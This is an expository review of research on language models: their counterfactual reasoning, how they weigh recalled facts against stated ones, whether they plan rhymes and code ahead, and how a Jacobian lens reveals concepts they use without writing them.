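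Familiar words also help small models with formal questions about cause and effect. *Caliper* (2026) replaced the variable names in such questions with anonymous ones. On questions about the effect of a change, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 52.0%, and the average drop across five models was 7.6 percentage points. On true counterfactuals, the average drop was only 2.7 points. However, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini scored only 54–57% on those questions with the original names, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy had little room to fall, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that the models reason more soundly about counterfactuals.

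### Familiar tasks with altered rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks that language models did well. One changed task was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. To add 27 and 35, you add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so you write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 63, whereas in base 10 it is 62.

They also asked the models a simpler question to check that the models had understood the new rule, such as which number comes after 28 in base 9 (the answer is 30). The table gives the results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which they told to think step by step.

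| Task and change | Usual rules | Altered rules | Check on the altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Legality of chess openings, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Coordinates of objects, with north and south swapped | 98.0% | 71.0% | 100% |
| The card game SET, with one rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Logic, with premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

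In the chess task, GPT-4 always named the new starting squares of the knights and bishops correctly, but its accuracy in judging whether openings were legal was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The question about starting squares was usually a separate prompt, so the correct answers show that GPT-4 could represent the new rule, but not that it still represented the rule while judging the openings. The low accuracy therefore looks like a failure to carry the premise through, but GPT-4 may not have been representing the premise at that point.

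Some altered tasks may be harder, but difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern. GPT-4 scored higher in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%) than in base 9 (38.6%) and base 11 (56.5%). Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, but people write about them less often, so the model had probably seen fewer examples. Adding 16 worked examples to the prompt raised its base 9 score to 88.4%.

A newer benchmark, *MemoReason* (2026), applies the same idea to reading. It pairs factual documents with invented ones built from the same templates, so the document structure and the logic of the questions stay the same. Models still did worse on the invented documents.

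### Inferring a hidden value

In these tests the prompt contains everything the model needs, so the model doesn't have to infer anything from a past outcome. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that many earlier tests also didn't require this inference, and so made models look better at counterfactuals than they were. Their test uses short programs like the one at the start of this section. For each program they wrote two versions of the question, one that reveals the hidden value and one that gives only the program's output.

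The reasoning models QwQ-32B and o4-mini, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, were nearly perfect when the prompt revealed the hidden value. The next table shows how these two and three other models did when they had to infer the value. Several hidden values can fit the same output, so a model had to list every possible answer to score a point.

| Model (tested in 2025) | Simple branches | Nested branches | While-loops | Three hidden values |
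|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 74.4% | 42.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 54.9% | 73.0% | 58.5% | 41.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6% | 59.0% | 46.9% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 4.4% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.3% | 32.8% | 9.0% | 37.0% |

The reasoning models got less than half of the counterfactuals right only on the programs with three hidden values, although Vashishtha and colleagues state the result without that limit. Many combinations of values may fit the output of those programs, so part of the drop may come from the amount of calculation.

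The models' written reasoning shows some of what went wrong. Some models assumed an arbitrary value, such as r = 3, because the problem seemed too complex. Others split the problem into more and more cases without reaching an answer. Vashishtha and colleagues also count it as a failure when a model tries every possible hidden value in turn. This is a slow but valid way to infer the value if the model finishes the list.

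The model o4-mini then graded the plan and the calculations in the reasoning separately. Larger Qwen2.5 models calculated more accurately than smaller ones, but they were no better at following the three steps. Greater size therefore helped more with calculating than with recognising that something had to be inferred first.

Training can improve reasoning from a false premise, depending on the method. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on programs with simple branches, by having it imitate a stronger model's reasoning or by rewarding correct answers. Its score on new programs of the same kind rose from 13.9% to 59.0% with imitation and 67.8% with rewards. On while-loops, which the training didn't include, its score fell from 3.3% to 2.1% with imitation and rose to 8.1% with rewards. The reward-trained models also improved on counterfactual word problems in mathematics, although they had trained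 only on code. Their remaining difficulty was mostly with the calculation.

### Open-ended "what if" questions

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 220 hypothetical questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. No program can calculate the answer to such a question, and many different answers are reasonable. The questions came from sources such as the *xkcd* "What If?" site and alternate history forums. Of the 220 questions, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 concern both.

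GPT-5.4 scored every answer in two ways. It first divided the answer into claims and causal links, and judged whether the text clearly supported each link. It then graded the answer against criteria written for that question, such as whether it kept to the premise and covered the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two scores. The last two columns of the table cover only weak answers (final score below 60), and one answer can have both faults.

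| Model | Causal links | Criteria | Final score | Weak answers that drift from the premise | Weak answers with causal gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 14.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 38.8% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 35.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 38.8% | 59.9% |
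| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 38.6% | 66.5% |

An answer drifts when it departs from the premise, for example by assuming that people in a world without smartphones order taxis through an app. It has a causal gap when it states a consequence without explaining how the premise would lead to it. Causal gaps were more common than drift for every model.

The model may have left out steps it could have supplied, though, because the prompt asked for a careful and direct answer. A prompt designed for causal reasoning raised GPT-5.5's final score from 64.6 to 67.3.

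The ranking doesn't seem to depend on the judge, since Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the six models in the same order. The automatic scores correlated at 0.83 with human scores, while different humans' scores correlated at 0.94 with each other.

The same six models did much better on tests with fixed answers. They scored 90–93% on IfQA, which asks factual questions with a false presupposition, and 77–86% on CounterBench, which asks formal questions about cause and effect. GPT-5.5 scored 92.6% on IfQA and 83.6% on CounterBench. These scores show that the six models can usually follow a stated supposition to a short answer. They are weaker evidence about true counterfactuals because, as Vashishtha and colleagues point out, CounterBench describes the full causal structure, so the models don't have to infer anything hidden.

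### Recalled facts against stated facts

A model may revert to real-world facts after reading a false premise. One account is that a mechanism that recalls facts from training competes with one that copies what the prompt states. In the previous section's texts about cups, both colours were in the prompt, but here one of the competing answers is stored in the model's weights.

Ortu and colleagues (2024) tested this account with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can either recall "Apple" from training or copy "Google" from the prompt. They concluded that a few attention heads determine which word it produces. These heads attend to "Google" and raise or lower its score, while the score of "Apple" stays about the same.

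Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments. GPT-2 small ranked the recalled answer above the copied word in only 5% of cases. Multiplying two heads' attention to the copied word by five raised this to 46%. The main results also held in Pythia 6.9B, a larger model. But in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the strongest copying head or strengthening two opposing heads raised the share of recalled answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the competition between recall and copying in Llama involves many more components, or the logit lens, which they used to find the heads, missed the important ones.

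The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the attention heads. When the second sentence was changed to a question, "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 small gave the recalled answer about half the time without any intervention. Many of its earlier answers therefore came from repeating a sentence it had just read, and may not have involved accepting a premise.

The choice of topics affected the results too. More than half of the original prompts were about cars or electronics, and many of those products have names that include the maker's name, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". Strengthening the two heads made the recalled answer win mostly in these categories and in telecommunications. In other categories, the copied answer usually still won.

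*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) reports a broader test, which gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models generally relied more on recalled facts, but this varied widely between model families. Further training after the initial text prediction also had inconsistent effects. It raised the share of recalled answers by an average of 20.9 percentage points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 and lowered it by 12.7 points in Qwen3.

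Small changes to the prompt could switch a model between giving the answer it recalled and following the false statement. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with a sentence beginning "Of course" changed the share of recalled answers by 95 percentage points. Inserting about 100 words on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, but lowered it by up to 39 points in some Ministral-3 models. The paper also cites work from 2025 in which attention heads that favoured recalled facts switched to favouring the prompt after a slight change in how the two conflicted.

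The evidence therefore supports a competition between recalled and stated facts, but not a fixed set of attention heads that decides it in every model. The experiments also test only how a model repeats a stated fact, not how it draws further conclusions from one, such as inferring that the Polish parliament probably meets in London if London is the capital of Poland.

A model may also repeat the false statement because it cannot recall the true fact. The smaller Pythia models, for example, could not name the author of any book in the test even without a false statement in the prompt.

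### Carrying over what was inferred

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, studied abduction in a setting simple enough to have exact answers. They trained small transformers on lists of numbers instead of text. Each list contains pairs of numbers that follow the rule

y = βx + u,

where β is the same for every pair in a list and u is random noise that differs from pair to pair. After the pairs, the list picks one of them and gives a new value of x. The network has to predict what y would have been for that pair, with the same noise.

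Suppose β is 2 and the chosen pair is x = 1, y = 5. The noise u must have been 5 − 2 × 1 = 3. If x had been 4, y would have been 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. The network is given neither β nor u, so it has to estimate β from all the pairs and get information about u from the chosen one.

A 12-layer transformer did this with nearly the lowest possible error. Older recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, also learned the task but needed more pairs in each list. Transformers with only attention layers could also do it. When the total number of attention heads was fixed at eight, networks that spread them over more layers generally made smaller errors. More varied training data also helped, including on lists drawn from a different distribution.

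Networks without attention did no better than always guessing the average. This was inevitable, because a transformer needs attention to move information from the chosen pair to the position where it answers. The result shows that attention is necessary, but it doesn't show which part of the network does the arithmetic.

The transformer's advantage also did not extend to a harder task. Miller and colleagues trained networks to predict how predator and prey populations would have changed from a different starting point, under the same random disturbances. The transformer had the largest error of the four designs, though the differences were small.

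The networks were trained on correct counterfactual answers, which records of real events never contain, so their success doesn't contradict the proof that factual records alone can't determine such answers. The result shows that a transformer can learn to carry hidden circumstances over from one case to another, but it doesn't show that a language model learns to do this from ordinary text.

It is also unclear whether the network represents the noise, u, at all. As in the correction for the boat, the network could add the effect of changing x to the observed outcome, which gives 5 + 2 × (4 − 1) = 11 without calculating u. This shortcut produces exactly the same predictions as inferring the noise first. Editing u in the activations, as described earlier for the boat's current, could distinguish the two methods.

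## Do language models choose later words before they write the earlier ones?

The rest of the text a language model is writing is a future state that the model will produce itself, unlike the state in a "what if" question, which someone else has supposed. Chess and Sokoban networks can represent their own later moves and use them to choose the present one. A language model might similarly represent later words and use them to choose earlier ones, although its basic training only rewards it for predicting the next token.

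Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the first line restricts the last word of the second line but leaves the words before it open. A model could write the second line without planning its ending and choose a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how Haiku produced the second line, they trained another network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's feed-forward stages from 30 million features. Only a small fraction of these features are active at once, and researchers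 label each one based on the texts that activate it.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, had activated features for the rhyming sound, which then activated the features for the two candidate words. The "rabbit" features later helped to produce the final word of the second line.

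The transcoder only approximates Haiku, so the researchers tested this account by editing Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The edit changed the middle of the line as well as its last word, because "like a starving" fits "rabbit" but not "habit". The researchers also traced the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons.

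Lindsey and colleagues could also make Haiku end a line with a word that doesn't rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they inserted the features for "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "green" or "rabbit" made the line end with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the carrot couplet, they replaced the planned words with "green" at each position in turn, and the edit worked only at the line break.

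The 70% figure measures how well an inserted word controls the line, not how often Haiku plans on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the features, or Haiku may not have planned.

### What counts as planning

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model forms an early representation of a later word, or of a property such as its sound, which helps determine that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned one. Suppressing "rabbit" gave evidence of both.

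Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would be evidence of forward planning. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation probably doesn't affect the model's choice of "is".

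Researchers can sometimes decode a later word that the model hasn't planned in either sense. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can easily predict the later numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to write them.

Hanna and Ameisen tested a more realistic case, in which models had to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. Before the models began the sentence, probes could often predict which of four common animals would appear, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 in the best cases, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to another animal. The story switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The model may have relied on information stored at earlier tokens, which the patch left unchanged. However, the words before the animal also showed little sign that the model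 was preparing for it. For example, one continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would fit many other animals.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set out criteria for telling planning from improvisation. They used sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, describe a network's activity with features that are mostly inactive. A feature counts as planning for a later word if it passes two tests:

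1. When the researchers apply the logit lens to the feature's direction, the later word is among the top tokens.
2. When they subtract the feature at an early position, the next token changes, at least one token between it and the later word changes, and the later word disappears from the output.

If a feature points to the word but only affects the output just before the model writes that word, the model is improvising. The researchers leave a case unclassified if the word already appears in the prompt. They do the same if the edit makes the model write nonsense, since the word may have disappeared because the edit damaged the output in general.

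Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features passed both tests. One group of features responded to sounds such as "et", and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Together they seem to have selected the rhyme. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step. The model apparently improvised, so a good rhyme alone is not evidence that a model planned it.

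The first criterion requires the feature to point to one particular word, so the criteria could miss a less specific plan. For example, a model might choose at the line break to end the next line in the sound "-it" without yet choosing between "rabbit" and "habit".

### Three studies of open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Haiku because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. Three studies from 2026 ran related tests on open models, mostly looking for a planned sound. One of them, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), compared where in a model probes can decode a rhyme with where editing the rhyme's representation changes the output.

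| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen | Ma and Rui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families | 5 Qwen3 models | 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families |
| Parameters | 1 to 32 billion | 0.6 to 14 billion | 0.6 to 70 billion |
| First lines | 1,050, in 10 rhyme families | 985, on 43 topics | 1,200 for probes, 5 pairs for patching |
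| Edit | Add the average difference between two rhyming sounds | Suppress features for one sound and strengthen those for another | Copy in an activation from a line with a different rhyme |
| Measures whether the words in between lead to the rhyme | Yes | Yes | No |

### Where is the rhyme stored?

To steer a model from an "-ing" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme, Maar and colleagues took the average difference in activations between lines with each rhyme, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single token. Given the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

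Steering at the last word of the first line could switch all the models to the new rhyme, and most produced it about as often as they normally rhyme. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui found a similar pattern. Their probes predicted the rhyming word much better from the line break than from the first token of the next line, at least in the largest model of each family. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. Their patching results were very different. The table shows how often the second line switched to the new rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

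| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the line break carries information about the rhyme, but that information has almost no effect on the second line. Attention may have copied it from the last word of the first line without any later step using it.

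Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time. Patching the first line's last word was effective in early layers but lost most of its influence around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, reaching 63% success at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. When the researchers changed only what these heads copied from the last word, 57% of second lines switched to the new rhyme.

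These figures are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. But a steering test on more data showed the same change of position, with success rates of 85–95% at the line break.

Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't depend on the line break alone. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to just the line break or just the last word, the model still rhymed well. Its rhyming suffered badly only when they blocked both.

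The two studies therefore agree about where editing the rhyme works in the models they share, but they describe it differently. Maar and colleagues call planning universal because they count the effect at the last word as forward planning. Ma and Rui say a model affected only at the last word is conditioning on that word. They find a planning site at the line break in just one model, but they did not test Gemma 2 9B, the other model in which steering at the line break worked.

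The stricter description seems better to me as an account of what the last-word edits establish.

The last word of the first line is already in the text, and a model has to represent its sound to rhyme with it. An improvising model could look up that sound when it reaches the end of the second line. Editing that representation would then change the sound the model has to rhyme with, without changing any decision about the second line.

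A rhyming sound stored at the line break is also less specific than the stored word that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku. Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between "light" and "night", which share a rhyming sound. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

An edit can also come too late to test planning. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to replicate the Haiku result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, the next word had to rhyme with "about". Suppressing Gemma's features for "-out" and inserting one for "around" at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" to 46%, but an edit there acts on the very next word. It had almost no effect at any other position. In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin reports that the same edit has no effect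 at the line break in these models.

### Do the words in between prepare for the rhyme?

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues gave models the second line of a couplet without its last word or the first line. One such fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick". If a model that can't see "brick" still chooses an "-ick" word more often than chance, the words in the fragment must favour that sound. All the models chose words with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written while a model was being steered towards a new rhyme also led to that rhyme about as often as normal lines led to theirs.

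Hanna and Ameisen got mostly negative results. Steering switched the rhyme in about 40% of couplets in the larger Qwen3 models. This is evidence of forward planning, given that Qwen3-14B normally rhymes only about 60% of the time. The researchers then removed the last word from the line written without steering and the one written with it, and had the model complete both with the steering still on. If the model had chosen the earlier words of the steered line to lead to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often after them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line. With the steering off, it completed the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

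Differences in method might explain the disagreement, but the choice of models doesn't, because Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models. They hid the first line, so only the words in the second line could favour a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line visible and kept steering the model, and these strong signals could have hidden a small contribution from the second line's words. Their edits also covered only the rhyme features that an automatic rule could find, and the rule missed many.

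The two sets of results are compatible if most of the preparation happens near the end of the line. In Qwen3, features that detect the approaching end of a line make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59–93% of the steering effect in four couplets, and they usually mattered most near the end of the line.

Hanna and Ameisen also found a few couplets in which Qwen3-14B represented a specific word shortly before writing it, such as "night" before "in the night". When they strengthened the features representing such words in ordinary stories, the model produced phrases like "She saw a cat in the night". Writing "in the" makes "night" more likely, so such a short plan could raise the scores in the test with the hidden first line, even if the model had not planned the whole line. Neither group ran the other's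 test on its own couplets, so this explanation is untested.

### Articles and verbs

The choice between "a" and "an" tests planning over a shorter distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active at "is" and that activated features for "an". Setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while strengthening random features did not help. The edits had almost no effect when the noun takes "a", probably because "a" is the more common article and models choose it by default.

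This is evidence of both forward and backward planning, though only one word ahead. The planning also depends strongly on model size. Qwen3-14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

A similar test used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model should continue with "is 1". Models with 8 billion parameters or more always chose "is" correctly, but smaller ones often wrote "are". The smaller models still wrote "1" after "are", so they could do the subtraction but didn't reliably use the result to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models often changed the number to match.

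A model that plans in one language may not plan in another. In Spanish, where a model has to choose "el" or "la" before a noun, none of the Qwen3 models chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time. Editing the planning features had little effect, mainly because few were active.

Maar and colleagues tested how models choose between "a" and "an" by steering them at the end of a question. When the expected answer was "an elephant", steering towards "whale" made the model use "a" more often. This worked in all 23 models, but the noun itself changed much less reliably on questions that strongly suggested one answer. Steering may therefore have sometimes changed the article without changing the planned noun.

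They addressed this problem in a small test on Gemma 3 27B with questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" On this question, steering made the model write "is" instead of "are" in 93% of cases and "1" instead of "3" in 58%. Adding "is" to the prompt never produced "1", so steering must have affected the number through something other than the verb. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, however, steering changed the number only 9% of the time, and it never changed a 1 to a 3.

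### Does planning increase with scale?

All three studies found stronger signs of planning in larger models, but size alone doesn't predict where a model uses the rhyme. Editing the line break changed the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The open models date from 2024 and 2025, so their weak results on planning whole lines may not hold for today's most capable models.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways to improve their predictions. Backward planning is especially demanding because the model has to learn which earlier words suit each planned word. Ordinary training also shields the model from some of the consequences of failing to plan. If it predicts "a" where the training text has "an accountant", it still receives the correct "an" before predicting "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning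 on its own output has to continue from its mistake, which may encourage planning more strongly.

Instruction tuning seems to help too. In Maar and colleagues' rhyming tests, instruction-tuned models generally showed stronger planning than their base versions.

### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues applied their criteria to 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve. They found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and the results for the other 36 were inconclusive.

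One task was to write a Python program that sorts a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Python counts from 0, so the program has to refer to that item as number 1. After the name of the list, the model normally writes a comma and then an instruction on how to sort. A feature for "1" was already active before the comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote "1", and the program failed.

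The base version of the model solved all 11 tasks in which the tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 in which it planned. The planned tasks may simply be harder. But the base model also made plans of its own, and some of them were wrong. In a task that required the formula

n(n + 1)(n + 2) / 6,

it represented both the "2" from this formula and a minus sign from an incorrect one, and then wrote the incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the correct formula. The base model had represented the right continuation all along, but a competing plan had determined what it wrote.

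## What concepts does a language model use without writing them?

A planned rhyme affects a line of verse before the rhyming word appears, but other concepts may affect an answer without ever appearing in the text. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model can first work out that the animal is a spider, though the word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

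In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that Anthropic's Claude models use without writing them. They searched for representations that a model could put into words if the text called for it, then tested what else those representations do. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The Jacobian lens

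The logit lens reads a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first estimates the activation's effect on the last layer.

Suppose a researcher slightly changes one number in an activation and lets the run continue. The numbers in the final-layer activations may then change a little, both at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues averaged such tables over a thousand passages of 128 tokens:

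J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t),

where h(t) is the activation at one layer and token t, and h_final(t′) is the final-layer activation at token t′. The average covers all the passages, all tokens t, and every t′ from t onwards. Each layer has its own J. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's usual output stage:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)).

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the token scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, in an average context.

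Averaging the effects of a direction over several texts helps separate the concept it represents from how the model uses that concept in one text. Suppose a small push along a direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of four texts. It also raises "eight" by 4, but only in a text about counting legs, and "web" by 4, but only in a text about gardens. "Spider" then ranks first with an average of 2, while "eight" and "web" each average 1, but "eight" would have ranked first if we had used only the text about legs.

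In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda explains why it helps to base a lens on later tokens as well as the next one. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves the fact that Jordan played basketball. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, but it may well come up later. A lens based only on the next token could miss it.

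On six sets of prompts involving known steps that the model does not write, the J-lens found those steps more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. An independent explainer, *J-Space* (2026), shows the difference in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" ranked first in the J-lens list at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only from about layer 26.

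### From a list of words to the J-space

The J-lens assigns each token a vector that points in the direction in which a small push raises the token's average score most steeply (*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, 2026).

There are more tokens in the vocabulary than numbers in an activation, so a sum of enough of these vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, and only with positive weights:

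h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c₂₅v₂₅.

The J-space is the set of all activations that equal such a short sum. An activation's J-space component is the short sum closest to it, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that component. Both share the same list of numbers, so the J-space is not a separate part of the network.

The lens gives mostly noise in the first 38% or so of the network's depth. From there to about 92%, it shows concepts that often persist over several tokens, and in the last few layers it mostly shows the next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack such concepts or the lens can't read them there.

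To estimate how much the J-space holds at once, researchers added vectors to a sum until the next one improved the match to the activations no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median was about 25 vectors. Those vectors explained at most 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared near the top of the lens's list at one layer or another, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 appeared near the top after Sonnet had read only the first few, including those it hadn't reached yet. Many vectors together seem to represent the category. When the words switched from animals to colours, reading a single colour displaced most of the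 animals.

### Holding a concept in mind

In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top J-lens token at several layers was "orange". In the last layers it was "edly", the rest of the word. When the researchers told Sonnet to evaluate 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

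The target concept almost never appeared without an instruction. It appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it, and most often when the model was told to think about it. But just mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it, so the citrus example is weak evidence that the model controls what it represents. The arithmetic example is stronger evidence, because the prompt contains neither 9 nor 7.

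### Swapping the spider for an ant

To test whether the model uses an unspoken concept, the researchers swapped it for another. Suppose an activation contains an amount a of the "spider" vector and an amount b of the "ant" vector. The edit exchanges the two amounts:

h′ = h + (b − a)v_spider + (a − b)v_ant.

If a is 5 and b is 1, the edited activation contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. When the researchers made this edit at every token of the prompt about webs, Sonnet's answer changed from 8 to 6.

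They repeated the test on 50 questions that require one unspoken step. The answer that fits the new concept came first in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The unspoken concept therefore often, but not always, determines the answer.

The edit could also have changed the answer directly, if the "spider" vector contained a little of "8" and the "ant" vector a little of "6". To check this, the researchers also swapped the vectors for the answers. Swapping the unspoken concepts took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that later layers still had to compute the answer.

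A similar swap changed a decision. A prompt described a series of choices between A and B that ended with A, and told Sonnet that the last result had made it happy in one version and sad in the other. Sonnet had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter. Both versions named both strategies, but at the end of the prompt the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these concepts between the versions reversed the choice in each.

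The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They found a direction for each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts about that concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split each direction into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in one experiment and 10–15% in the other.

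In the first experiment, the model selected an item, such as a sport, and then named it. The second experiment used 90 questions with an unstated step. The table shows how often a swap put the new item among the model's top five answers in the first experiment, and how often the new answer was its top answer in the second.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Questions with an unspoken step |
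|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder is much larger but has less effect on the answer. The last row suggests that most of its effect comes from later layers using it to rebuild the concept in the J-space.

### One concept in several operations

A model may need the same concept for different purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Sonnet prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and used the same edit each time to replace "France" with "China" inside the model. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The paper argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit should have changed at most one answer.

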